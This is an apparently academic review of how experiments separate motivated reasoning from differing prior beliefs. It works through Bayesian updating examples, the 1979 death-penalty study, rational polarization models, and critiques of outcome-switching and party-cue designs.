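# Experimental Designs for Separating Directional Motives from Differing Prior Beliefs

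## Wanting a conclusion and already believing it

People engage in motivated reasoning when a wish to reach a particular conclusion changes how they process the evidence. Psychologists and political scientists have used the idea to explain why smokers doubt health warnings and why American partisans disagree about climate change. This explanation is hard to test because people who want a claim to be true usually already believe it, and belief alone can produce much of what looks like wishful thinking. Experimenters have therefore looked for ways to vary the wish while holding the belief constant, or the reverse.

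Much of the argument goes back to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half opposed. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result.

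The students then rated the studies on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated how well the research had been done at 1.5 on average for the study that found deterrence and −1.6 for the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Ratings of how convincing the studies were split the same way. Both groups had read the same material, but at the end supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents that they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

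The polarization result made the study famous, but it is the shakier of the two. The students judged for themselves how far their views had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarization after mixed evidence happens, but infrequently. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, goes further and argues from many randomized experiments that people on both sides of an issue move a little in the direction of whatever evidence they get. Neither finding removes the gap in the ratings, which can be read in two quite different ways.

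On one reading, the students wanted to be right about the death penalty, so they looked for faults in a study that threatened their position. On the other, they had no preferred conclusion. A student who sincerely believes that executions deter murder will be surprised by a study that finds otherwise, and surprise is a fair reason to suspect the methods. If a bathroom scale shows that you lost twenty kilos overnight, you suspect the scale. Kunda (1990) grants in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review that shaped most later work, that the 1979 result fits either account.

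Lord and colleagues' recruitment made it even harder to tell wanting a conclusion from already believing it. They chose students whose attitude to the death penalty, belief about deterrence and opinion of the existing research all agreed. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, insist on separating beliefs, which are estimates of what is true, from preferences, which are likes and dislikes. Lord and colleagues' selection rule excluded people whose beliefs and preferences conflicted, such as those who hate the death penalty but think it works, and they would have been the informative participants.

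Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. Even attitude polarization may not distinguish directional motives from differing prior beliefs, since Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that it is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say what a wish adds to someone's reasoning, one needs a standard for reasoning without it. The usual standard is Bayes' rule. Call the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence the prior, and the probability afterwards the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80% becomes 4 to 1:

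posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a source is correct 75% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, its message that the claim is true has a ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. This posterior is the Bayesian benchmark, and most experiments in this field measure how far people's beliefs fall from it.

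Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is 80% sure that it deters murder, and an opponent is 20% sure. Both read a study that favours deterrence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The supporter's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92%, and the opponent's from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. The opponent still thinks the death penalty probably doesn't deter murder, and the two remain 49 points apart, yet neither has made a mistake. For this reason, the legal scholar Kahan, in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, calls it invalid to infer bias only from people keeping their position, or failing to converge, after reading contrary evidence.

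If an equally good study then finds no deterrence (a ratio of 1/3), both readers return exactly to where they started. Balanced evidence cannot push people apart if they use the same likelihood ratios, but Bayes' rule does not require them to. As Kahan notes, the rule is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which leaves open how to arrive at either. Someone who trusts criminologists and someone who does not can assign the same study very different ratios and both apply the rule correctly.

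Gerber and Green derive a test for bias from this. If two people are equally uncertain beforehand, and consider a source equally credible before they know what it will report, then the report should move them equally if both are Bayesian. A person who moves less because the news is unwelcome is biased. Most of the studies they reviewed could not apply this test, and they concluded that the results were either indeterminate or consistent with Bayesian learning.

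### Accuracy motives and directional motives

Kunda's review distinguishes two kinds of motive people can have when they consider a question. A person with an accuracy motive wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional motive wants a particular conclusion. "Motivated reasoning" now nearly always refers to the directional kind, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

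Experimenters create an accuracy motive by giving participants more reason to avoid errors without making any particular answer more attractive. They might tell participants that they will have to justify their judgement to other people. In the studies Kunda reviews, participants given such instructions relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The instruction helped when people heard it before seeing the evidence but had no effect when they heard it afterwards, which suggests that it changed how they processed the information and not just how they reported it.

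Directional motives have limits. Kunda argues that people cannot simply decide to believe what they like. In her account, they search their memory for facts and rules of inference that would support the conclusion they want, without noticing that the search is one-sided, and they draw that conclusion only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The 1979 experiment hints at these limits. When students had seen only a study's result, supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved in the same direction. A finding of deterrence shifted supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4 points towards the death penalty, and the contrary finding shifted both groups against it. The groups diverged once they had read the study's methods and the criticisms of them, which gave them material to argue with. Experimenters should therefore expect a directional motive to have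 a partial effect, which is larger when the evidence is open to dispute.

The two motives can also operate together. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats them as separate quantities, so a person can care a great deal about getting the answer right and still badly want a particular answer.

### Motivated reasoning as a third factor

A directional motive enters the arithmetic as one more multiplier:

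posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × M

M is greater than 1 when the person wants the claim to be true, less than 1 when the person wants it to be false, and exactly 1 when the person does not care. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the terms easier to estimate by regression.

The formula also shows that an experimenter who knows only a person's prior and posterior can calculate the product of the study's ratio and M, but not either factor separately. Suppose the opponent from the earlier example reads the study and goes from 20% to 27%, where the benchmark was 43%. The odds have risen by a factor of 1.5. The opponent may have taken the study at its full ratio of 3, and a wish then halved the effect (M = 1/2). Or the opponent may have sincerely considered it a mediocre study with a ratio of 1.5, in which case M was 1.

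Some models have no separate term for the motive. In Kahan's, the motive alters the likelihood ratio, which is mathematically equivalent for a single piece of evidence. Gerber and Green model the bias by shrinking unwelcome reports, so that a partisan reads a report of corruption in the party as milder than it is. Their model and one in which a wish multiplies the odds by M make different predictions about a message that carries no information. Such a message can shift belief if the wish multiplies the odds, but should move nobody if the wish only shrinks bad news, because there is nothing to shrink.

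### Confirmation bias and plain error

Confirmation bias is easy to mistake for motivated reasoning. It means giving evidence too much weight because it agrees with one's prior, whether or not one likes the conclusion. Some researchers also use the term for seeking out agreeable sources, which is a different behaviour. Kahan distinguishes confirmation bias, in which a person's existing belief determines how much weight they give the evidence, from motivated reasoning, in which some goal other than accuracy does. The two are hard to separate in politics because partisans' loyalties have also shaped their existing beliefs, so a reader who seems to be protecting a prior may be protecting the loyalty that shaped it.

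Plain error is a broader category and can occur without a wish or a favoured hypothesis. The most important kind here is conservatism, which means revising beliefs less than the Bayesian benchmark in either direction. For example, someone who treats every likelihood ratio of 3 as if it were 2 is conservative.

Wanting a conclusion and already believing it are easiest to tell apart when a person expects something unpleasant. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that she has inherited a harmful gene, and badly wants not to have it. She takes a test that is correct 75% of the time. The table shows how likely she would think it is that she has the gene after each possible result, for four ways of reasoning.

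| Way of reasoning | After an alarming result | After a reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 92% | 57% |
| Motivated reasoning (M = 2/3) | 89% | 47% |
| Confirmation bias (counts an agreeing result as 6 instead of 3) | 96% | 57% |
| Conservatism (counts 3 as 2) | 89% | 67% |

After the alarming result, confirmation bias and the patient's wish push in opposite directions, which they could not do in the 1979 sample. But motivated reasoning and conservatism both lead to an answer of 89%, so an experimenter who delivered only bad news could not tell a hopeful patient from one who underreacts to all evidence. After the reassuring result, the two answers differ by 20 points, so a study of this kind needs news in both directions. It also needs a neutral control, the same task with no preferred outcome, to show how large the ordinary errors are.

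Some evidence suggests that each process can occur largely without the other. Gerber and Green describe an experiment in which Koehler gave participants preconceptions about fictitious scientific issues and then had them rate research on those issues. Participants gave lower ratings to research that contradicted their new beliefs. They had little apparent reason to prefer either side of a made-up controversy, except perhaps to avoid having been wrong, so at least part of the 1979 pattern probably does not depend on wanting a particular conclusion.

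In 1987, Kunda tried to hold beliefs fixed while varying the stakes. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little. Among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, consumption made no difference. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. This is better evidence for a directional motive than the death-penalty study, but it isn't decisive. The women had chosen their own coffee habits, and a woman who drinks a lot of coffee and is in good health has some personal evidence about the danger to women that a male drinker lacks. But that difference in evidence doesn't explain as well why there was no gap when the article described the risk as mild.

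Most real cases probably involve both wanting a conclusion and already believing it. Hutmacher and colleagues report that Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured beliefs and wishes separately in the same participants and found that both contributed to biased judgements.

### Why the difference matters in practice

In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) compare two climate sceptics who dismiss the same scientific report. The first has little trust in scientists and would have given the report little weight whatever it concluded, while the second dismisses it because of its conclusion. A survey would record them as identical because they end up with the same opinion.

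A communicator can reach the first sceptic with evidence that meets the sceptic's own standards, or through a messenger the sceptic already trusts. Druckman and McGrath suggest that for some audiences this might be a religious authority instead of a scientist. Stronger evidence will still have some effect on the second sceptic, because M multiplies the likelihood ratio rather than cancelling it, but the sceptic's wish will also distort how they read the next report. Removing the distortion requires changing what the person stands to gain or lose by reaching each conclusion, or making accuracy matter more to them.

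An experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, described by Druckman and McGrath, suggests that the second approach can work. Americans read about a 2007 energy law presented with a Democratic endorsement, a Republican one or none. Without a request to think about accuracy, people favoured the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. Among participants asked to justify their position on the law, the endorsements made no difference. Another group had to justify their party affiliation instead, and Druckman and McGrath warn that such a prompt may lead people to express support for their side without changing their actual beliefs.

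Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that incentives for accuracy reduce motivated reasoning only to a certain degree. Such incentives also do little for people who don't know a better way to reason. In studies that Kunda cites, incentives and appeals to be accurate failed to remove hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that one knew it all along, and people who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant information than people who did not. If people's answers still differ from the Bayesian benchmark when accuracy is rewarded, the remaining gap may therefore come from a strong wish or an ordinary mistake, and only the neutral control can show how much of it comes from mistakes.

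## Why biased-looking updating can be rational

The students in Lord and colleagues' study could have given low marks to research that contradicted them because it sincerely surprised them. A reader with no stake in the answer should judge such research in light of their prior beliefs about both the claim and the people who supplied the evidence. With some combinations of these beliefs, the reader could even become more confident after reading evidence on both sides.

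### Doubting the messenger

Anna is 80% sure that a new bus line has reduced traffic in her town. Ben puts the chance at 20%. Neither of them cares which answer is true. They ask a consultant. Both think there is a 50% chance that he has studied the question and will answer correctly, and a 50% chance that he is bluffing and will decide his answer by flipping a coin. He tells them that the bus line has not reduced traffic.

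If traffic has not fallen, the chance of hearing this answer was 75%, which combines a 50% chance that the consultant knows and a 25% chance that he is bluffing and the coin lands that way. If traffic has fallen, the chance was only 25%, because he would give this answer only if he were bluffing and the coin landed that way. The likelihood ratio against the claim is therefore 3 for both Anna and Ben. Anna's odds go from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57%, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 1:12, or 8%.

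The answer should also change what Anna and Ben think of the consultant. Before he spoke, Anna thought there was a 10% chance that he was an expert who would give this answer (50% × 20%) and a 25% chance that he was a bluffer who would give it (50% × 50%). After hearing it, she should think the probability that he is an expert is 10/35, or 29%. For Ben the two figures are 40% and 25%, so he arrives at 40/65, or 62%. They started with the same opinion of the consultant and heard the same answer, but Ben now thinks he is about twice as likely to be an expert as Anna does.

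Anna gave the unwelcome evidence its full weight, and she moved further than Ben did (23 percentage points against 12). An experimenter who collected only these ratings might conclude that she had dismissed it. But she rated the consultant after learning his answer, whereas the likelihood ratio depends on what she thought of him before. *Reasoning about climate change* makes the general point that it can be more reasonable to decide that a source is unreliable than to decide that much of what you know about a subject is wrong.

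Koehler recognised in 1993 that biased-looking updating can be rational, in a study whose participants rated research on fictitious scientific issues. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, cite Koehler's analysis as one of the few that compared such ratings with a formal Bayesian model, and it found them consistent with Bayes' rule. They also cite Koehler's caution that a habit can fit Bayes' rule without being desirable by every standard. For example, a scientific field might reasonably want its referees to judge methods without looking at the results.

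Anna would be wrong, however, to discount the consultant's answer again because he has only a 29% chance of being competent. Her low opinion of him already comes from her prior about the bus line, so she would be using that prior twice. She would treat his answer as having a ratio of 1.8 and end at 69% instead of 57%. Ben, making the same mistake, would end at 6%. This is confirmation bias in the strict sense, but researchers cannot detect it from the ratings, because Anna rates the consultant at 29% whether or not she makes the mistake.

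Anna should use her new opinion of him when he speaks about something else. If he next endorses a claim about the town's water supply that she and Ben both consider 50% likely, Anna should go to 64% and Ben to 81%. After some years of such updates, two people can trust quite different newspapers without either having been unreasonable at any step. Gerber and Green's test for bias requires two people who find a source equally credible beforehand, and outside a laboratory such people may be hard to find on any subject they have followed for long. Party loyalty raises the same difficulty. As Little and Nunnari (2025) note in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, voters who sincerely think their party tends to back better policies learn something from its endorsement.

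### Moving apart on the same evidence

Anna and Ben moved in the same direction, but two people can also move apart after reading the same evidence and both be rational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe several normative strategies that would produce this, although Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that they could imagine none. In the simplest example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith has the white pieces and becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. The other thinks Jones has them and becomes more confident in Jones. They move apart because they disagree about who is playing white, which determines which player the evidence favors.

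Jern and colleagues then build a model of the death-penalty study. The supporter is 80% sure that executions deter murder, and 80% sure that the experts' consensus is that they don't. The opponent is equally sure of the opposite on both points, so both think they disagree with the experts. Both also assume that a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right. If the experts are wrong, they assume that the experts' bias contaminates the research and a study is equally likely to come out either way.

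They now read two studies that contradict each other. That would happen 18% of the time if the experts were right and 50% of the time if they were wrong, so the contradiction is evidence that the experts are wrong. If the experts are wrong, the supporter thinks executions probably do deter murder, and the opponent thinks they probably don't. When both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the supporter's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88% and the opponent's falls from 20% to 12%.

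In a second model, which does not assume distrust of experts, the deterrent effect can take four values, from very weak to very strong, and a study usually detects the true one. One study finds a very weak effect and another finds a very strong one. Together they make the middle values less likely, so each reader becomes more confident in the extreme they already favoured. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues choose, the supporter ends at 85% and the opponent at 15%.

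These models work because something besides the claim affects what the evidence looks like. Jern and colleagues prove that if other factors affect the evidence only through the claim, people who agree on the likelihoods cannot move in opposite directions, whatever their priors. The proof also rules out convergence, in which the more confident person becomes less confident and the other becomes more so. Any set-up that allows convergence also allows divergence, and vice versa, though observers have often treated the first as sensible and the second as absurd. Benoît and Dubra's argument about attitude polarization has the same basis, since people differ in what they know about a secondary matter that affects what the evidence means.

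Even a single piece of evidence can move people's beliefs further apart. In 1975 Batson gave religious and less religious participants a story in which church leaders had covered up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. The more religious participants became more certain of their faith, and the others became less certain. In Jern and colleagues' model, a Christian worldview includes the expectation that others will challenge the faith of true believers, so a challenge fits that worldview well. With their figures, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87%, and a sceptic's falls from 18% to 14%. They suggest a similar account of a 1991 study by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that plant staff had safely contained. A reader who thinks accidents are inevitable and good plants contain them will find the story reassuring, while one who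 thinks a safe plant has no accidents will not.

An obvious objection is that anyone free to invent a third variable can make any behaviour look rational. Tappin and Gadsby accept this, and conclude that much of the evidence establishes neither bias nor Bayesian reasoning, since fitting a Bayesian model to people's ratings does not show that they reasoned in a Bayesian way. Jern and colleagues likewise claim only that the data cannot rule out that the 1979 students reasoned as their models describe. Particular models can still be tested. The first one requires supporters of the death penalty to believe that most experts disagree with them, and an experimenter could ask them whether they believe this.

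Some existing results do not fit the models. The first model reproduces most of the step-by-step changes in the 1979 data. However, it predicts that supporters who read the unfavourable study second would then become slightly less supportive, and they became slightly more supportive. Lord and colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied, so the discrepancy may be noise. In two later studies, one of them about the Kennedy assassination, only participants with strong prior views moved apart, and Jern and colleagues say that their models cannot account for this.

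Jern and colleagues drew probabilities at random for three kinds of model that allow rational divergence, and between 4.8% and 11.7% of the draws produced it. These figures show that the effect doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers, but not how often it occurs in real disputes, which are not random draws. Among real people it also seems to be uncommon. Tappin and Gadsby review the literature on the "backfire effect", in which people become more confident of a belief after seeing evidence against it. A few experiments have found it, but Wood and Porter looked for it among more than 10,000 people on 52 political topics and did not find a single case. Rational polarization therefore matters mainly because it means that polarization, if observed, would not prove a directional motive. In everyday research the consultant example is the more serious problem, because people rate evidence by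 its agreement with their priors in nearly every setting studied.

### Most drivers above the median

Researchers on overconfidence have drawn similar conclusions about motives from beliefs measured at a single point in time. In a classic survey, 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver, though only half can be. This result does not show that drivers flatter themselves, as Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) explain in *Managing Self-Confidence*, drawing on earlier work by Benoît and Dubra among others.

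In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, 50 are safe, 50 are unsafe, and only unsafe drivers have accidents. Twelve of the unsafe drivers have had an accident, so they know they are unsafe. The other 88 have clean records, and 50 of them are safe, so each should conclude that there is a 57% chance of being in the safer half. If a survey asks all 100 drivers for a yes or no, 88% will honestly put themselves above the median without making any error in reasoning.

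If all the drivers know that half of them are safe, and they update rationally, the probabilities they give for being safe must average 50%, as they do in this example (88 drivers at 57% and 12 at zero). If the 88 drivers had each said 80%, the average would have been 70%, which no set of clean driving records could have justified. An experimenter can therefore learn more by asking for probabilities than by asking for a yes or no.

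Even an average above 50% could be disputed, because drivers may not agree on what safe driving is. Someone who thinks it means keeping to the speed limit will probably do so, and someone who thinks it means quick reactions may have practised them. Both can rate themselves highly and be right by their own definition. Mobius and colleagues conclude that beliefs measured at one moment are a poor guide to how people process information, so they instead tracked people's beliefs as news arrived.

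### A wish that acts like a prior

Following beliefs over time does not by itself separate directional motives from differing prior beliefs. Little and Nunnari point out that people who think a claim is very likely because they want it to be true respond to news much like people who think so because of real earlier information. Little formalizes this point in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (*Political Behavior*, 2025). The reasoning is easiest to follow in Little's earlier model of belief formation.

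In that model, from Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, a person who has seen evidence s settles on whichever conclusion θ makes this sum largest:

log f(θ | s) + v(θ)

The first term is the accuracy motive. It is the logarithm of the probability that Bayes' rule gives to θ after the evidence. The second term, v(θ), is the directional motive, or how much the person values believing θ. Bayes' rule lets us split the first term into the likelihood of the evidence and the prior, minus a constant that is the same for every θ and so cannot affect the choice. The person is therefore looking for the θ with the largest value of

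log f(s | θ) + [log f(θ) + v(θ)]

The evidence appears only in the first term. The bracket contains the prior and the wish, which affect the person's response to evidence only through their sum. A person with a wish and prior f(θ) therefore reaches the same conclusion, whatever the evidence, as a person with no wish and a prior proportional to f(θ)exp(v(θ)).

For a claim that is either true or false, the same step amounts to moving a bracket in the odds formula:

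posterior odds = (prior odds × M) × likelihood ratio

Carla, for instance, has seen evidence about the bus line that would leave a neutral person at even odds. She also campaigned for the line, and her wish multiplies the odds by 4, so when asked, she says 80%, as Anna did. After hearing the consultant's answer, she lowers her estimate to 57% and puts the chance that he is competent at 29%, just as Anna does. As long as Carla's wish stays the same, no further message about the bus line will distinguish the two women.

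Carla responds fully to the bad news despite her strong wish. The wish affected her belief before the experiment began and is already reflected in the 80% she reported, so an experimenter who compares her first answer with her second will find Bayesian updating. M appears between a prior and a posterior only if the wish also affects how the person responds to the new evidence. People's wishes may therefore have shaped their prior beliefs even if a study finds no bias in how they update.

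The same holds for estimates on a scale, where the effect of a wish can fade as quickly as that of an honest prior. Suppose the evidence so far would lead a neutral voter to rate a governor's performance at 50 out of 100, and a loyal voter's wish raises this to 60. A news report as informative as everything known before then points to 40. The neutral voter moves to 45. In Little's model with bell-shaped beliefs and a wish of constant strength, the distortion is proportional to the remaining uncertainty (the variance), which the report has halved. The loyal voter's extra 10 points therefore shrink to 5, giving an estimate of 50. A voter with no loyalty who honestly started at 60 would also arrive at 50, the average of 60 and 40.

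Distrusting the source of bad news doesn't reliably indicate a directional motive either. As Little shows, wanting to believe one thing can distort a person's beliefs about other things they don't care about. A reader who likes a politician and sees a report of corruption may conclude that the newspaper is biased, because this lets the reader keep a good opinion of the politician and a coherent set of beliefs. A reader with solid grounds for thinking the politician honest would reach the same conclusion about the newspaper. The same ambiguity arises in elections. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) shows that its model of voters with directional motives maps onto standard models of fully Bayesian voters who have different preferences or information.

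Researchers often control for people's prior beliefs when testing whether party identity distorts their judgement of evidence, and this adjustment can change the result. *Reasoning about climate change* describes correlational work on the idea that people who think more analytically are more biased in favour of their party. That relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for prior beliefs about climate change. The more reflective participants were giving more weight to their priors. Controlling for priors removes a false sign of motivated reasoning if the priors came from evidence, but a real one if they came from partisan wishes. *Reasoning about climate change* therefore treats a relationship that disappears after the adjustment as compatible with either accuracy or directional motives.

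### When the likelihood is unknown

Suppose an experimenter wants to know only whether a wish has a further effect when new evidence arrives, and measures every participant's belief before and after they read a newspaper article. The two measurements still reveal only the product of the article's ratio and M. A reader whose belief drops from 20% to 10% after an article that seems to support the claim may sincerely have taken it as evidence against the claim, with a ratio of 4/9. As Little and Nunnari point out, judging such a change by Bayes' rule requires knowing how strong the article is as evidence, and there is no agreed figure for that.

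The experimenter could ask readers how strong they think the article is and check whether their beliefs moved by that amount, but this would miss motivated reasoning if the reader's wish distorts the likelihood ratio, as in Kahan's model. A motivated reader would report the distorted ratio, update by the correct amount for that ratio, and pass the check.

Laboratory work from the 1960s shows that people can misjudge likelihoods even when they have no preferred conclusion. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, review experiments in which participants saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags, such as one with 60% red chips and another with 40%, and judged which bag the chips came from. Participants updated in the right direction but too little, which is the conservatism described earlier. Their answers fitted their own estimates of what each bag would produce better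 than they fitted the true probabilities, and training them to make better estimates reduced the conservatism. Many participants were therefore reasoning fairly well from wrong likelihoods.

In some of these experiments, participants saw a sequence of chips whose evidence should have cancelled out, but their estimates did not return fully to where they started. Participants had no loyalty to a bag of poker chips, yet an observer would probably have attributed the same pattern to loyalty if the subject had been abortion or gun control.

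Hahn and Harris use this history to ask what a researcher must show before calling something a bias. In ordinary speech the word means unfairness. In research on judgement it means a systematic departure from a standard such as probability theory, and one that should leave people with worse judgements or outcomes. In statistics it is a technical term that implies no blame, and a biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. A nurse with an unreliable thermometer who adjusts every reading towards normal body temperature is biased in this sense, but will be closer to the truth for most patients. Anna does something similar when she uses her prior to moderate what the consultant tells her.

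The meaning of "confirmation bias" has changed in the same way. In the 1960 experiment that made the idea famous, Wason studied how people search for evidence when they are trying to discover a rule about numbers. His participants need not have wanted their guesses to be right, and most found the rule in the end. The term now covers so many habits of searching, remembering and weighing evidence that it largely overlaps with motivated reasoning, though Hahn and Harris note that the original finding had nothing to do with motives. They propose working out what an optimal reasoner would do in the participant's position and comparing that with what the participant did. Researchers who skip this step are comparing participants with their own intuition, and would have wrongly judged Anna to be biased.

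### What an experimenter can fix

Controlling the strength of the evidence, the motive, or the order of information helps an experimenter distinguish motivated reasoning from differing priors. A newspaper article has no agreed likelihood ratio, but an experimenter can supply messages that are correct a known share of the time, as Mobius and colleagues do. The experimenter can also use messages that contain no information about the question, which should not change a Bayesian's beliefs, whatever the prior. Both methods are less realistic, since Little and Nunnari observe that political news seldom comes with a stated accuracy. Carla's wish could not be detected because it was already part of her prior, but if the experimenter records the prior first and then assigns a stake at random, the stake cannot have affected the prior. For ordinary news of unknown strength, the experimenter can give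 two groups the same information in different orders. The groups should end up with the same beliefs, unless something that one group learned early gave its members a reason to resist the rest.

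## Judging studies that switch the result or the source

In most experiments on political bias, everyone sees the same material except for one detail that makes it welcome or unwelcome. In outcome switching, participants read about the same research methods, but the experimenter varies whether the result is welcome or unwelcome. In a party-cue experiment, participants read the same proposal, but the experimenter credits it to either their own party or the other one.

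Lord and colleagues' death-penalty study is the model for outcome switching. In the best-known party-cue experiment, Cohen (2003) showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy and told them that most members of Congress from one of the two parties strongly supported it. Participants from both parties viewed the policy more favorably when their own party backed it.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, trace the reasoning behind both designs to the principle of invariance, which holds that a judgement should not change when only irrelevant details do. Someone who accepts a health programme described by the number of people it will save should not reject the same programme described by the number who will die. Likewise, a reader's opinion of a study's methods should not depend on which party likes the result. The argument works only if the switched detail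 is irrelevant to what participants are rating.

### The size of the effect

Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments of these two kinds, with 18,815 American participants. They left out experiments whose two versions differed in substance. They also left out those that measured only people's general attitude afterwards, since prior beliefs can legitimately affect that attitude. The average correlation between how congenial the material was and how favourably people rated it was .245 (95% confidence interval .208 to .280). With groups of equal size, this means their average ratings differed by about half a standard deviation.

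The average effect was about the same for liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255), and for studies that switched the source (.251) and those that switched the content (.236). Individual experiments varied far more. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a given study could lie between almost zero and .49. The nine unpublished studies averaged .139, compared with .266 for the published ones. The two largest effects in the collection come from Cohen (.696, with 79 participants) and the 1979 study (.643, with 48), so these famous studies are a poor guide to the typical effect size.

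Averaging across experiments reduces chance error but doesn't remove a flaw they all share. Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on prior beliefs are hard to rule out completely. They argue that such explanations are less plausible when studies match their materials closely and ask participants about the quality of the material instead of its conclusion.

### The switch changes two things at once

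Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that both designs violate a condition called excludability. This condition requires that the version of the material people are assigned affects their answers only through the factor under study, here the wish to reach a congenial conclusion. But changing the result also changes how well it fits a reader's prior beliefs. Anna, who had no stake in the bus line, gave the consultant a 29% chance of being competent after he contradicted her, and would have given him 62% if he had agreed. In an outcome-switching experiment, this 33-point difference would have been counted as bias, even though she made no mistake.

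Random assignment does not solve this. It makes the two groups' beliefs similar on average, but one group then gets a result that agrees with those beliefs and the other gets one that doesn't.

Party cues raise the same difficulty because an endorsement is informative. Druckman and McGrath list three reasons why a partisan might support a climate policy more when it comes from their own party. The label may change what the partisan thinks the policy contains. It may make them want to protect their party identity, which is the directional motive the experimenter is looking for. Or the partisan may use the survey to cheer for their side without changing their opinion. Even moving away from a policy that the other party endorses can be sensible. Druckman and McGrath cite Lupia and McCubbins's argument that a listener who thinks a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposite interests should do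 the reverse of what the speaker advises.

If people use the party label as a substitute for knowing the policy, the label should matter less when they know more. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested this in two large experiments. Giving people information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. This suggests that at least part of the usual effect is informational, though policy details could also make it harder to justify following the party out of loyalty.

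Researchers still disagree about how much these objections weaken the evidence. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier work as a whole does not seem to justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable, but Williams (2023) defends the theory in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*.

### Controlling for prior beliefs

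The obvious repair is to ask participants beforehand what they believe and to control for their answers. Simply adding the prior to a regression achieves little, because random assignment has already balanced it between the groups. The analyst has to let the effect of the switched result depend on what people believe and, separately, on what they want:

rating = a + b·R + c·belief + d·preference + e·(R × belief) + f·(R × preference)

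R is 1 if the study supports the claim and 0 if it contradicts it. The coefficient e measures how much more the switch affects people who believe the claim, and f measures how much more it affects people who want the claim to be true. A directional motive should appear in f. Estimating f well requires participants whose beliefs and preferences conflict, the kind Lord and colleagues excluded.

Errors in measuring the prior can still produce a false f. Suppose that wishes have no effect on ratings and only beliefs matter. Let ρ be the correlation between people's true beliefs and their preferences, and let λ be the share of the variation in the belief scale that reflects true belief, with the rest being noise. If the preference scale is accurate, the regression credits preferences with this fraction of the effect of true beliefs (with both in standard deviations):

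ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

When ρ and λ are both .8, the fraction is about a third. The preference scale picks up the part of belief that the noisy belief scale misses. Recruiting more participants makes the false effect look more certain. Asking about the belief in several ways lets the analyst estimate the noise and correct for it.

Even a perfect measure of one belief would not fully separate motives from priors. Druckman and McGrath describe a prior as a best guess together with a degree of confidence in it. Two people may give the same estimate of how many murders the death penalty prevents, but the more confident person will be more surprised by a study that finds otherwise. Controlling for a prior also hides the influence of any wish that has already shaped it, as Carla's wish had shaped hers.

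### Kahan's defence

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) accepts that many experiments in this field are invalid but defends one version of the switching design. Part of his defence concerns what to measure. He imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study supporting human-caused climate change and all give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of the Republicans have read it before, so their beliefs already reflect it and do not change. The average gap between the parties grows from 38 to 55 percentage points, even though nobody has distorted the evidence.

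Kahan therefore looks at how much weight people give to a piece of evidence rather than whether they change their minds. Each participant sees one version of the evidence, and the experimenter varies what it means for the participant's political or cultural group. The experimenter also classifies people by group identity instead of prior belief about the issue. In one experiment, participants watched a film of a demonstration. Some were told that the protesters opposed abortion, and others were told that they were campaigning for gay rights. People with the same cultural outlook disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians, depending on which cause they thought the protest was for.

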